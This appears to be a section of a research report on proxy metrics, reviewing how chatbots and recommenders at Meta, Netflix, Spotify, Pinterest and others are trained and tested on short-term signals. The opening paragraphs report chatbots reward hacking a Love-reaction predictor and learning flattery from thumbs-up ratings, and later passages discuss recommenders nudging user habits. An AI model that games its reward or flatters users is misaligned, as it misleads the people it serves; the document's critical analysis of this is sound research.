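Companies have since trained chatbots on feedback from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), by researchers at Meta, describes a model that predicts whether a reply will get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can click. The researchers found that its predictions reliably indicated how users would later respond to a new chatbot. They then trained a chatbot to raise the predicted chance of a Love reaction, alongside separate objectives for helpfulness and safety. In live A/B tests, Love reactions rose by as much as 28%. But the researchers also report reward hacking, in which the chatbot raised its score without giving better replies, and they had to balance the objectives carefully. The increase in Love reactions is evidence that training moved the proxy, but it doesn't establish whether people were better off.

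*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), about chatbots in production, describes a similar difference between predicting with a proxy and training on it. The team built models to predict whether a user would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. In comparisons between versions of the chatbot, both models' results closely matched the team's main measure of quality. But the team concluded that neither was suitable as a direct training target, because a chatbot could exploit the models' biases.

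One bias arose because feedback came just a few messages late. Users often gave no rating when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, then gave a thumbs-up to the answer that followed. A model trained on these ratings undervalued the questions that had made good answers possible and preferred long replies. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and pleasantries, so the model learned to favour flattery. The team compares this to OpenAI's sycophancy problem with ChatGPT.

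It now uses these predictions as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies, and trains on the highest-ranked replies. This weakens the incentive to exploit the predictions, because a reply must also do well on the other scores, but flattering replies that do so can still enter the training data.

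## Comparisons of proxies with long-run results in past experiments

Some companies have run tests long enough to measure both the proxy and the slow outcome on real users. Their records show how often an early decision based on the proxy would have matched a later one based on the outcome. But people designed the changes in most of these tests, so the results may not apply to changes that a learning algorithm finds by trying to raise the proxy.

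### Launch decisions after two weeks and two months

The most direct comparison comes from Netflix. Zhang and colleagues took 200 tests of personalization algorithms, with 1,098 test arms between them, each a group of members who got one new version. They measured every version's effect on members' daily average over 63 days, then checked how well they could have predicted it from the first 14. Their autosurrogate is a linear regression with a separate weight for each day:

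$$\hat{\mu}_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{14}\beta_t\, Y_{it}$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is member $i$'s value on day $t$. One version of the index used weights fitted on the same members' behaviour before the test, and the other used weights fitted on a different test in the same part of the product. On average, both versions gave the same effects as direct measurement, but large errors were more common than a normal distribution would predict.

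If Netflix launched every version with a significantly positive effect, using the two-week index would have led to the same decision as waiting two months in about 95% of cases. Of the versions launched using the index, 79% would also have had a significantly positive effect at two months (the precision). Netflix would have launched 65% of the versions with a significantly positive two-month effect (the recall), and none whose measured two-month effect was significantly negative.

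Because most versions fail, even a rule of never launching anything would have agreed with the two-month result most of the time. If all three percentages describe the same decisions, only about 105 of the 1,098 arms deserved a launch by that result, so this rule would have agreed about 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the index. The index would have led Netflix to launch about 68 of the 105, miss 37, and launch 18 others. The lack of harmful launches is better evidence for the index. Since 21% of arms had significant effects at two months, about 125 arms must have had negative effects, and the index would not have led Netflix to launch any of those.

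The two measurements also overlap, because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average. They come from the same members too, so if an arm happens to get unusually active people, its index and its two-month result will both be too high. The agreement therefore probably overstates how well the index tracks a version's true effect.

Zhang and colleagues argue that faster testing more than makes up for the missed launches. With 65% recall, a company needs about 53% more tests to find as many good versions, while shortening tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to 300% more. This assumes that extra tests require few resources, that gains from different tests add up, and that the mix of true effects stays the same as the number of tests grows. The last assumption seems the most doubtful. Engineers who need ideas for four times as many tests may run out of good ones, or start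 trying whatever seems likely to raise the index.

### Effects that change size

A proxy can show the right direction of an effect but understate its size, and so lead to the wrong decision. Pandora, a music service that plays advertisements between songs, randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine groups and kept the assignments for 21 months (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). The group with the most advertising heard more than twice as many advertisements as the group with the least. According to a seminar abstract from the Toulouse School of Economics (2019), listeners were three times as sensitive to advertising as a month-long experiment would have suggested.

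Suppose a service plays more advertisements and earns 2% more per hour of listening, but people listen 1% less after a month. Revenue seems to rise by about 1%. But if people eventually listen 3% less, revenue falls by about 1%. The early measurement correctly showed that people disliked the change, but the company would still have launched it.

Even a six-month test may be too short. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports another Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, in which the effect on subscriptions stabilized in less than six months but the effect on listening took over a year. The right length for a test therefore depends on the outcome as well as the product.

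In another example from participants in the 2026 industry workshop, Sigerson and colleagues report that a change in content ranking on social media can take about a month to produce half of its long-run effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, it reaches about 15% of that size after seven days and 75% after 60 days. Other effects shrink over time. When Pinterest tested badges, the increase in daily users fell from 7% to 2.5%. Multiplying all early results by the same number would make at least one of these estimates worse.

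### Indices learned from users and from experiments

A surrogate index is supposed to correct for such changes by using data on past users. Researchers used Pandora's 21-month experiment to check methods that estimate long-term effects from observational data. Sigerson and colleagues report that many of these estimates were biased and some had the wrong sign, even though the methods included rich controls, repeated observations of the same people and instrumental variables. One likely difficulty is that people who listen more also hear more advertisements, so more advertising can correlate with more listening even if it drives people away.

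Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the surrogate index on nine randomized trials of development programmes, including cash transfers, deworming and psychotherapy. The trials took place in countries such as Colombia, Kenya and Pakistan and had results from 5 to 20 years later. The researchers set aside these long-run results, predicted them from earlier surveys, and compared the predictions with the actual results. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, and the bias was negative with every fitting method they tried.

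They suggest that the surveys missed some of the ways the programmes helped people, and that the prediction models were biased. They did not find that models that predicted individual outcomes more accurately gave less biased estimates of effects. So a video service whose index accurately predicts which users will stay can't conclude from that alone that the index will correctly estimate a new recommender's effect on retention.

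The index was more precise, with standard errors averaging 52% of those from the actual long-run results. If its bias is always 0.05 and the direct estimate has standard error $s$, the index has the smaller expected squared error when

$$0.05^2 + (0.52\,s)^2 < s^2,$$

which means $s$ must be above about 0.06 standard deviations. That is roughly the standard error of a trial with 600 people in each arm. In a larger trial, people who can afford to wait should prefer the direct result.

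Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index's estimate as a reasonable lower bound. This makes sense for programmes meant to improve people's lives, whose unmeasured effects are probably mostly good. It would be a dangerous rule for notifications or advertising, where the effects that a short test misses are more likely to be annoyance and lost trust.

An index used only to choose between actions can get the size of an effect wrong as long as it gets the sign right. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) used an index to decide which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. In an experiment with about 45,000 subscribers, the newspaper lowered the price for 806 of them from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The researchers predicted long-term revenue from the first six months of revenue and reading, and used the predictions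 to find a rule for offering discounts.

After 18 months, they compared this rule with one based on actual revenue. The two rules made the same choice for 72% of subscribers. The index's rule earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber than the revenue-based rule, with a 95% interval from $24 less to $5 more. With only one month of data, the index's rule did no better than offering no discounts, unsurprisingly, because the discount was still running and nobody had yet reacted to the price going back up. Rules that maximized early revenue did not detectably beat offering no discounts, even with six months of data.

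This is a fairly good result for the index, but the interval is wide and the first six months make up a third of the 18-month period. Yang and colleagues also estimate that their approach gained the newspaper $4–5 million over three years, but that figure is a projection from the index, so it isn't separate evidence that the index works.

The workshop participants generally preferred to learn an index from past experiments rather than from ordinary user data. But learning from experiments alone requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and few companies have enough relevant ones. Sigerson and colleagues mention a 2026 case study in which Meta used past experiments as instruments to predict the long-term effects of new ones. They list this method as one way to reduce bias from chance errors shared by the proxy and the outcome.

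The participants also found it hard to beat an autosurrogate, partly because the slow outcome often includes the early days that the autosurrogate measures, as at Netflix. The participants also judged proxies mainly by whether they led to the right decision, which is easier than getting the size of an effect right. Autosurrogates do worse when the outcome is a rare event, such as booking a trip, or when the company launches something very different from its existing product.

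Another advantage of a simple index is that people can explain why it moved. The participants distrusted indexes that were too complicated for this. A manager using a complicated index might also not notice that a gain came only from extra notifications.

### When the sign reverses

Most of the participants thought it rare for an effect to change sign over time. Google has found that the short-run effect usually has at least the same sign as the long-run effect. A Microsoft team reported in 2012 that it could not find an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The participants suspected that reversals are overrepresented in public reports because surprising cases are more interesting.

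They may well be right, but there is little public evidence, as Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge. The Microsoft team's standard for a reversal is also hard to meet. The team wouldn't count a version whose early gain is significant but whose later loss is too small to reach significance.

The participants named three areas where reversals are more likely. One is changes to how a service judges the quality or relevance of content. Another is heavy monetization in games, which raises revenue until players leave. The third is pricing, where Airbnb found that the time between a booking and the stay can distort a short test. Sigerson and colleagues collect several cases from the first area:

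| What the company did | Early result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook used fewer quality measures in its ranking for a random group of users | After one month, most measures of activity were higher, with impressions up about 0.4% | After two years, activity was lower |
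| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in the holdout group |
| Bing deliberately gave people worse search results | People put more effort into refining their searches | People came back less often |

In Facebook's test of quality measures, most of the change came from turning off those against clickbait and "adsfarm" content. A team judging by impressions after a month would have concluded that users were better off without those measures. At Bing, people had to search more to complete the same task, so a proxy that counted searches would have improved because the service got worse.

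Some of these reversals took much longer than Netflix's 63 days. YouTube's loss had become a gain within three months, but Facebook reported the effect of relevant notifications after one year and the effect of weaker quality measures after two years. A company that checks its two-week proxy only against a two-month outcome could count changes like these as successes for the proxy.

In the earlier comparison of what delay protects against, some notifications raised first-week activity but drove people away by day 60. Facebook's notifications and quality measures show that this also happens on real platforms. In both cases, the version that did better on the quick proxy was the one people eventually used less.

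### Errors that the proxy and the outcome share

A company can look for good proxies by checking whether past changes that raised a measure also raised the slow outcome. But the chance differences between test arms described earlier affect both measures, so they can make a proxy look better than it is. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, separate these differences from the true effects. In simplified form,

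$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat{\tau}_S,\hat{\tau}_Y) = \operatorname{Cov}(\tau_S,\tau_Y) + \frac{c}{n}.$$

Here $\tau_S$ and $\tau_Y$ are a change's true effects on the proxy and the slow outcome, and the hats mark their estimates. The number of users in each test is $n$, and $c$ depends on how strongly the two measures vary together across individual users. The last term remains even if none of the changes has any effect. Sigerson and colleagues describe how to see this by shuffling users randomly between arms and repeating the analysis. Any relationship between the two measures in the shuffled data must come from chance.

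With clickbait, the shared error can have the opposite sign from the true relationship. People who click more also tend to buy more, but clickbait can raise clicks while reducing purchases. Suppose the true effects on clicks have a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.5 with the true effects on purchases, so the correct slope is −0.5. In tests with one million users, chance adds 2 to the variance and 1.5 to the covariance. The estimated slope is then

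$$\frac{-0.5+1.5}{1+2} = +0.33,$$

and clicks look like a good proxy for purchases. With 15 million users, chance adds only a fifteenth as much, and the slope is (−0.5 + 0.1)/(1 + 0.13) = −0.35.

Bibaut and colleagues found a milder version of this problem at Netflix. Across 96 comparisons between a new version and a control, the slope relating a short-term metric to a long-term one was about 50% larger with one million users per experiment than with 15 million. They estimated the error from differences among individual users and subtracted it, which removed about 63% of the bias in the median case.

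*The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) finds that correcting for shared chance error can make rankings less accurate when a team only wants to rank candidate proxies. The study used 262 past experiments on a consumer platform and 69 candidate proxies. The slow outcome was profit during the experiment and the following four weeks, and only about 10% of its variation across experiments reflected true effects. Proxies that shared more chance error with profit also tended to be better, so removing that error removed useful information. In simulations based on these data, the uncorrected method ordered 82% of proxy pairs correctly, compared with 64% for one full correction.

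An example from the paper shows how an exact correction can do harm. Suppose the true covariance with the outcome is 1.0 for proxy A and 0.8 for proxy B, and shared error adds 1.0 to A's figure and 0.4 to B's. The uncorrected figures are then 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the error reduces the gap to 0.2 but leaves the uncertainty from the limited number of experiments almost unchanged. A team would need about 16 times as many experiments to rank the corrected figures as reliably as the uncorrected ones.

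The two papers are compatible because they address different tasks. Subtracting the shared error gives a better estimate of how strongly the true effects on the proxy and the long-run outcome are correlated. Keeping it can give a better ranking of proxies when there are few experiments and the outcome is noisy, but only if product changes tend to move the two measures together in the same way that they go together among customers. Clickbait breaks this pattern by raising clicks without improving the long-run outcome, and a ranking that keeps the shared error will then favour clicks because the two measures are correlated among customers.

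Provenzano also measured how much better a method looks when its decisions are judged on the same customers they were based on. Decisions based on the uncorrected ranking scored 0.562 with the same customers and 0.249 with different ones. Zhang and colleagues used the same members for the two-week and two-month measurements, so their results may be too favourable for a similar reason. The size of the problem could be quite different at Netflix, which measured another outcome and ran other tests.

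### Weighting a proxy against the primary metric

Sometimes a team can measure its primary metric, the one it most wants to raise, during the test itself, but the result is too noisy to settle the decision. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, works out how much weight to give each measure in a combined score:

$$\hat{Z} = a\hat{P} + (1-a)\hat{Y}.$$

$\hat{P}$ is the estimated effect on the proxy and $\hat{Y}$ is the estimated effect on the primary metric. The team launches a version if its combined score is significantly above zero, and the best weight $a$ is the one that leads to the largest expected gain in the primary metric. For large enough tests, the best weights are approximately proportional to

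$$\left(\Sigma + (1+z^2)\frac{2\Omega}{n}\right)^{-1}\Gamma.$$

$\Sigma$ describes how the true effects on the two metrics vary together across past tests, and $\Gamma$ is the part of $\Sigma$ that involves the primary metric. $\Omega$ measures the noise from individual users, $n$ is the number of users in each arm, and $z$ is the threshold for significance. The middle term penalizes noisy metrics and shrinks as the test grows, so in a very large test nearly all the weight goes to the primary metric.

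Chou applied this to 15 Netflix tests with 50 arms, using clicks as a proxy for plays, the primary metric. About 60% of the arms had significant effects on clicks, and about 25% on plays. With fewer than about two million members per arm, the best score used clicks alone. At the median size of five million, clicks had 52% of the weight, and at 25 million only about 10%.

Relying on the proxy alone can cause more mistakes as tests get larger. Suppose a version raises clicks slightly but has no effect on plays. A larger test is more likely to detect the extra clicks, so a team that goes by clicks is more likely to launch it. In one of Chou's simulated settings, where the true effects on the two metrics have a correlation of 0.8, the team would launch a version with no effect on the primary metric about 28% of the time with 1,000 users per arm, and about 45% of the time with 20,000. The significance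 test is supposed to keep this rate at 5%.

The rule doesn't solve the problem of delay, because Chou's primary metric is available at the same time as the proxy. A team waiting for day-60 activity can't yet combine it with first-week results, but could still use the rule to reconsider a launch once the day-60 data arrives.

The weights also depend on past tests. If engineers find versions that raise clicks without raising plays, the old weights will give clicks too much influence until the team re-estimates them. In the Netflix example, the combined score would rise if clicks went up by one unit and plays went down by one, because clicks have slightly more weight. A combined score therefore still gives a system some incentive to raise the proxy, though less than the proxy alone would.

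### Long-run holdouts as validation

A company can check a proxy with a long-run holdout, in which it withholds a change from a group of users for months or years. Facebook, for example, applied fewer quality measures to one group of users. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few such experiments can show whether an index forecasts long-term effects well. However, engineers must keep an old version working during a holdout, and some users have to wait for improvements.

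Companies don't choose their long tests at random. They usually stop ordinary tests early if the effect is very large, whether good or bad, and reserve holdouts for the changes they consider most important. Because they are especially quick to stop versions that look harmful, they have more long-run data on gains than on losses. An index of proxies that matched the long-run results in past tests could still fail for a version with a larger effect than any in the sample.

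A long test can also be hard to interpret because the product keeps changing. Engineers add features and the recommender keeps training on new data, so the final difference reflects all of these changes, which is a problem for a team that wants to measure only one. The difference may still be useful for studying influence, because it includes the effects of whatever the recommender learned to do to its users during the test, which a test of one frozen model would miss. For the comparison to work, the recommender in the control group must not learn the same behaviour from data on users outside that group.

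### Versions that a search for a higher proxy would find

These comparisons mostly test proxies on changes that nobody chose for their effect on an index. The development programmes were meant to help people, and *The Boston Globe* tried its first discount before the researchers used the index to choose who should get one. Zhang and colleagues applied their index to Netflix's tests after they had run, so engineers probably weren't trying to raise it, although they may have been targeting similar measures of engagement.

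Searching for versions with higher scores could lower the index's precision. Suppose Netflix's engineers had found another 50 versions that raised activity for two weeks but had no effect over two months, and all 50 scored well enough on the index to be launched. Netflix would then have launched about 136 versions, of which 68 were good, so precision would have fallen from 79% to 50% while recall stayed at 65%. Netflix could not have detected this risk from the original 1,098 arms.

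The known reversals also involve the kinds of changes that such a search is likely to find. Turning off some of Facebook's quality measures raised impressions by about 0.4% in a month. For GenRec, the Netflix ranker described earlier, a gain of 0.006% counted as a significant improvement. The metrics are different, but a big test would easily detect an effect as large as Facebook's. Reversals can be common among the changes with the highest short-term scores even if they are rare among all the changes that engineers propose.

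Agreement between a proxy and the slow outcome is evidence that the proxy won't reward changes that drive people away, but it can't rule out influence that raises both, such as cliffhangers that create a daily habit. In a study like Netflix's, these would count as a success for the proxy even if viewers would rather watch less.

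## Deployed recommender systems that train on proxies

A recommender trained on a proxy applies it to every item it might show to every user, so nobody can review each choice the way a product manager can review a launch. *Driving User Satisfaction via Reward Shaping in a REINFORCE Recommender* (2022) notes that the system can then serve users only to the extent that its reward matches what they really want.

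A recommender that trains on a proxy also changes its own training data. It chooses what people see and then learns from how they respond, so if its choices change people, their changed responses go into the next update. Analysts who fit a surrogate index to last year's users, by contrast, work with a fixed record.

### One training cycle at Spotify

Zhang and colleagues describe such a cycle in their work on podcasts at Spotify. The app's home page has a shelf of up to 20 shows that the user has never played. Spotify narrows millions of shows down to a list for each user, then ranks the list by

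$$\text{score} = P(\text{discovery}\mid\text{impression}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{active days in 60}\mid\text{discovery}].$$

An impression means the show appeared on the user's screen, and a discovery means the user played part of an episode. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of trying one show and would then listen to it on four of the next 60 days. That show scores 0.4. A show that the user is twice as likely to try but would play on only 1.5 days scores 0.3, so it ranks lower.

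The slow outcome here is the number of days on which the user plays the show. Spotify's previous system estimated it only from people who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier, and gave every newer show the same standard value. The new system uses whatever listening Spotify has recorded so far. If it refits its estimates daily, one cycle goes like this:

| Step | What happens | Time since the recommendation |
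| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation | A user sees a new show on the shelf and tries it | Day 0 |
| Early signal | Spotify records whether the user plays the show again | One more value each day |
| Predicted long-term value | A statistical filter estimates 60-day listening from the days recorded so far | About a day |
| Parameter update | The show's estimated appeal to different kinds of listener changes | In the same refit |
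| Next recommendation | The new estimate affects other users' rankings | One or two days |
| Slow outcome | The user's complete record enters the estimate | Day 60 |

The real 60-day outcome therefore does enter training, but by then the system has updated itself about 60 times. The score counts only listening to the recommended show, so training never takes into account whether the user stays with Spotify.

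### Predicting 60 days of listening from a few

The filter assumes that each show has a typical listening curve, which gives the share of new listeners who play it on each of the 60 days. Complete records from past shows provide the average curve $\mu$, a matrix $\Sigma$ describing how curves differ between shows, and a matrix $V$ describing how individual listeners differ from their show's curve. When the first $\ell$ days of a listener's record $z$ are available, the filter revises the whole curve:

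$$\mu' = \mu + \Sigma_{:,1:\ell}\,\big(\Sigma_{1:\ell,1:\ell}+V_{1:\ell,1:\ell}\big)^{-1}\big(z_{1:\ell}-\mu_{1:\ell}\big).$$

The last bracket is the difference between what the listener did and what the filter predicted. The other terms turn that difference into a revised forecast for all 60 days, and they give the difference less weight if individual listeners vary a lot.

Suppose past shows averaged three active days per listener over 60 days, with a standard deviation of one day between shows, and first-week listening had a correlation of 0.8 with that total. A new show's first-week listening is two standard deviations above average. If the show has enough listeners to measure this precisely, the filter predicts 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6 active days. If it has so few that chance contributes as much variance as real differences between shows, the filter halves the adjustment and predicts 3 +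 0.8 = 3.8.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the filter to 200 shows from late 2021 and tested it on 200 from early 2022. Together, the two sets had 8.77 million listener records with 26 million active days, or about three active days per discovery, including the first day. The predictions were fairly accurate after ten days.

The filter also corrects its estimates sooner than the factored forecaster described earlier, which can't do so until the final outcome is known. If a show does well in its first week and then loses its listeners, the filter's estimate for it starts to fall in the second week. But the filter assumes that new shows come from the same distribution as old ones. Podcast makers who noticed that a strong first week led to promotion could release a burst of episodes at launch, and the filter would overrate their shows until the later data arrived.

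It also assumes that people who get the same recommendation at different times respond in the same way. This assumption is reasonable if the system only discovers which shows people like, but it would fail if months of recommendations had changed what people like.

### What early feedback is worth

Zhang and colleagues use the filter in Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm that learns which of several options is best while choosing among them. For each user, the algorithm randomly draws a plausible long-term value for every show, based on the data so far, and recommends the show with the highest draw. Shows with uncertain values are therefore sometimes recommended, and data from their listeners reduce the uncertainty.

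The theorem bounds regret, which is how much listening the system loses by not always recommending the best show. The bound is the one for an algorithm that waits for complete outcomes, multiplied by a factor that depends on how informative the early signals are. The factor is one if the signals are useless, and if they reveal the outcome perfectly, the bound matches the usual one for learning without delay. In the example above, with many listeners and no complete records yet, the factor is $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$. Raising the correlation from 0.8 to 0.95 would reduce it to about 0.3.

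In simulations using the real listening records, an algorithm that learned only from whether people came back the next day kept making serious mistakes. One that waited for complete outcomes did about as badly until day 60, when it began to improve. The algorithm with the filter did almost as well as one that could see all 60 days immediately. Without what it had learned from past shows, however, it did about as badly as the algorithm that waited.

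In another simulation, 60 shows were available at a time and a new one replaced the oldest each day, so each new show left after 60 days, just as its first complete results came in. The algorithm that waited for complete results never caught up, and the one with the filter had less than half its regret. Delay prevented learning here because shows left before the algorithm could use their complete results, and early signals made learning possible.

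### The live test

Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users. The live version ranked shows by their average predicted value, without Thompson sampling or any other deliberate exploration. The control group had the previous system, which used the same scoring formula and the same model of which shows people would try.

| Change per impression | Recently released shows | All shows |
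| --- | --- | --- |
| Discoveries | Up nearly 30% | Slightly down |
| Active days over 60 days | Up more than 50% | Up 7% |
| Minutes over 60 days | Up more than 50% | Up more than 10% |

The number of impressions hardly changed, so the gains came from showing different podcasts rather than more of them. Each discovery of a recent show also led to at least 15% more active days, since 1.5/1.3 ≈ 1.15. Six months later, Zhang and colleagues found that the new system had shown fewer recent podcasts that people soon dropped and more that kept their listeners.

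Of the deployed systems in this section, this experiment gives the best evidence of what a recommender can't learn while it waits for outcomes. Both groups had a recommender that aimed at 60-day listening, and the main difference was whether it could learn from the most recent 60 days. Letting it do so made a large difference to what it learned about new shows. However, the measures count only listening that followed directly from the shelf, so they can't show whether people listened to more podcasts overall or replaced one show with another.

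The ranking rule also limits the incentive to influence users. It credits a recommendation only with later listening to the recommended show, so it rewards promoting shows that create a habit, but not changing someone's tastes so that they enjoy other shows more. The habits are intended, since the earlier Spotify work behind the scoring formula starts from the hypothesis that recommendations improve long-term satisfaction by fostering "item-level listening habits".

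### Predicted feedback at Netflix

Netflix also trains on a mixture of observed and predicted behaviour, but people keep revising the reward. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes training on retention alone as impractical. Netflix instead computes a proxy reward for each recommendation from what the member did with it, such as playing a show, finishing it or giving it a thumbs-up.

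Some of this feedback takes weeks, and some never comes. Netflix doesn't want to wait for it, because an outdated recommender is particularly bad at recommending new titles. So a separate model predicts the missing feedback from what the member has done so far, and its predictions improve as the member does more. Suppose the reward is one point for a play, two for finishing and three for a thumbs-up. If a member has watched two episodes, and the model predicts a 60% chance of finishing and a 30% chance of a thumbs-up, the training example gets 1 + 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.3 = 3.1 points. If the member never rates the show, the 0.9 points for the thumbs-up remain a prediction.

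Pan and colleagues call their process "reward engineering". Staff propose how behaviour might reflect satisfaction, define a new reward, train a recommender on it and run an A/B test. Often, a technically better model earns more of the proxy reward but doesn't improve the longer-term metrics in the test, or makes them worse. Staff then adjust the reward and try again.

Long-term results can therefore affect which reward Netflix uses even if the training algorithm never sees them. This helps weed out bad proxies, since a reward that favours clickbait should eventually be rejected. But a reward that worked by making people watch out of habit would pass the same test.

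### Behaviours that predict return visits

In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (2022), Wang, Sharma and colleagues at Google looked for a proxy by studying people who had begun to use a service more often. They analysed 20 weeks of records from a platform with billions of users. Of two million people who started as infrequent visitors, only about 2.3% became frequent visitors within five months. In a 40-week analysis, those who did took a median of 14 weeks. A recommender that waited for this change would therefore have very little data to learn from.

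The researchers compared the two groups on behaviours such as how many topics people explored, how often they returned to the same item or topic, and whether they finished what they started. Several of these behaviours predicted who would visit more often, so the researchers made them part of the reward for a reinforcement learning recommender. They ran the analysis on two different five-month periods and got consistent results.

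Comparing people who started with the same visiting frequency removes one source of confounding, but a change in free time could still lead someone both to explore more topics and to visit more often. The live experiments are better evidence, and Wang and colleagues report that long-term user experience, measured by how often people visit, improved in them.

The researchers are unusually direct about influence, writing that the reward lets the system "nudge the users toward the desired user behavior patterns". They also criticise earlier methods for assuming that recommendations don't change people's interests, because this is often false in real products. They chose to encourage users to explore more topics because this predicted more visits, though it may well be good for people too.

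Pinterest uses a more specific behaviour, returning to a saved Pin. Pins are images and links that people save to their profiles. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) found that people who went back to a saved Pin sooner were active on more days over the following month, but acknowledged that this could be because active people come back sooner.

Pinterest added a label to its ranking model's training data to mark Pins that a user saved and then opened again within a week. Seeing a saved Pin again without opening it counted only on the day it was saved. The model learned to predict this label along with clicks and saves, and the ranking formula gave it 1.27 times the weight of a save. The label takes seven days to complete and doesn't include anything that happens to the user after that.

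The live test ran from 29 April to 26 June 2025, with about 12 million users in each group:

| Measure | Change in volume |
| --- | --- |
| Saves | +0.94% |
| Saved Pins opened again within a week | +1.18% |
| Total time spent | +0.39% |
| Active users | +0.10% |

More saves alone would account for about four-fifths of the increase in reopened Pins. The new model also had extra inputs describing how often people had returned to each Pin. The test is good evidence that the whole change made people slightly more active, but it doesn't establish that return visits to saved Pins were the reason.

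Jiang and colleagues also found that the new system shifted saves from finance, health and quotes to beauty, architecture and entertainment. People often saved Pins about crafts, parenting and health but were less likely to come back to them. Some of those Pins may have been useful without a second look, for example because someone had already followed the instructions, but a label based on return visits would not count that use.

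### Asking people whether they are satisfied

Companies can survey users to avoid treating all extra use as a good sign. Researchers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, show some viewers the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" after they watch at least seven seconds or half of it. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers use the answers to train the company's ranking model.

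The question appears on about 0.5% of views and fewer than 2% of those viewers respond, so a million views produce fewer than 100 answers. These would have almost no effect if they were added to the model's data on clicks and watch time. Li and colleagues therefore train a separate part of the model on the answers. They use pairs of videos in which one got a better answer than the other to move the main ranking towards the order that viewers gave. The main ranking still learns from behaviour, and the whole model updates continuously as new data arrives.

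To validate the survey, they checked that people who said they were satisfied with a video also engaged with it more than usual. This makes random answers less likely, but it doesn't connect the answers to anything that happened weeks later.

In a seven-day live test, the company's seven-day retention measure rose by about 0.04% and watch time by about 0.5% in two parts of the service. Satisfied answers increased by 0.9% in one part and 0.5% in the other, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Li and colleagues interpret the gains as "sustained user value", but the test was too short to show that they lasted. Still, it's encouraging that people watched more without becoming less satisfied.

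### Better matches or changed habits

The five systems differ in how often anyone checks that the proxy still predicts the slow outcome:

| System | Trains on | Basis for the link to the slow outcome | When the link gets updated | Final measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotify | Listening so far, then the full 60 days | Complete records from past shows | Show estimates at each refit; no stated schedule for the general pattern | 60-day listening per impression |
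| Netflix | Observed and predicted responses to a title | A/B tests of new rewards | When staff revise the reward | Longer-term test metrics, without published figures |
| Google | Behaviours such as exploring more topics | Predictions of visits over five months | Checked on two periods | Long-term experience in live experiments |
| Pinterest | Saved Pins that people return to | Correlation with activity over the next month | No stated schedule | Activity during a two-month test |
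| Kuaishou | Answers to a one-question survey | Correlation with behaviour on the same video | Survey model updates continuously, but without longer-term outcomes | Seven-day retention and survey answers |

If training on a proxy improves retention in a randomized test, the proxy probably carried some information about retention. The improvement could have come from better matches, such as a podcast that suits someone's existing interests, or from shows that keep people listening when they would rather stop, like the cliffhanger serials discussed earlier. Both produce more active days, so Spotify's filter would learn to promote both.

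None of the measurements in the table separates these explanations. Kuaishou's survey comes closest, because users can report that they kept watching reluctantly. But each question covers only one video, and a person can enjoy every video and still regret spending the whole evening watching. People also answer according to their current tastes, which the recommender may already have changed, as in the simulated preference shifts described earlier.

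A company could learn more by giving both groups the same recommender after the test. If the groups behaved alike, the gain probably came from the recommendations themselves, but if the difference persisted, the test had changed the users. A lasting difference wouldn't show whether users welcomed the change, because somebody who has found an excellent podcast will also keep listening. To find out, the company would need to ask people before the test how much they wanted to listen or watch, and then see whether the new recommender brought them closer to that amount or took them past it.

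## Reported cases in which the proxy was moved instead of the outcome

Sigerson and colleagues report an example of "metric gaming" that a participant in the 2026 industry workshop gave. A team finds that engagement at seven days correlated with engagement at 60 days in past experiments, so it adopts the seven-day figure as its proxy. It then starts sending notifications every seven days. The proxy rises because a notification arrives on the day of the measurement, which is unrelated to why earlier users stayed.

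Suppose 30% of users open the app on an ordinary day and 40% on a day when they get a notification. Notifications go out every seven days, starting on day 7, so none goes out on day 60. The notifications raise the day 7 figure by 10 percentage points. If past changes raised the day 60 figure by 0.6 points for each point gained on day 7, the team expects a gain of 6 points on day 60 and gets none.

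This example is a participant's illustration, not a documented incident. But it fits the participants' general view that an index works well only for the kind of change it was derived from, although at least one of them thought a broader measure could work for several kinds.

In the documented cases, a product team, content creators, or a model in training moved the proxy. Only the cases where a model learned to move its own proxy are direct evidence about a system's incentive to influence its proxy. The others are evidence about people, who also decide which systems survive the selection loop.

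### A team that raised its proxy by 20%

Something close to the workshop example has happened in real experiments, according to Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify. *When Proxy Metrics Break* (2026) describes a team whose changes raised a proxy by 20%. When the long-term data came in, the metric the team cared about had barely moved.

He doesn't name the team, the proxy or the dates, but he explains the mechanism with Spotify's like button. People who like a song often intend to hear it again, so likes are a sign that they will return. But a team can also get more likes by making the button bigger or animating it. Those extra likes are weak evidence of what people want to hear, and people may later find their libraries full of songs they don't much care for.

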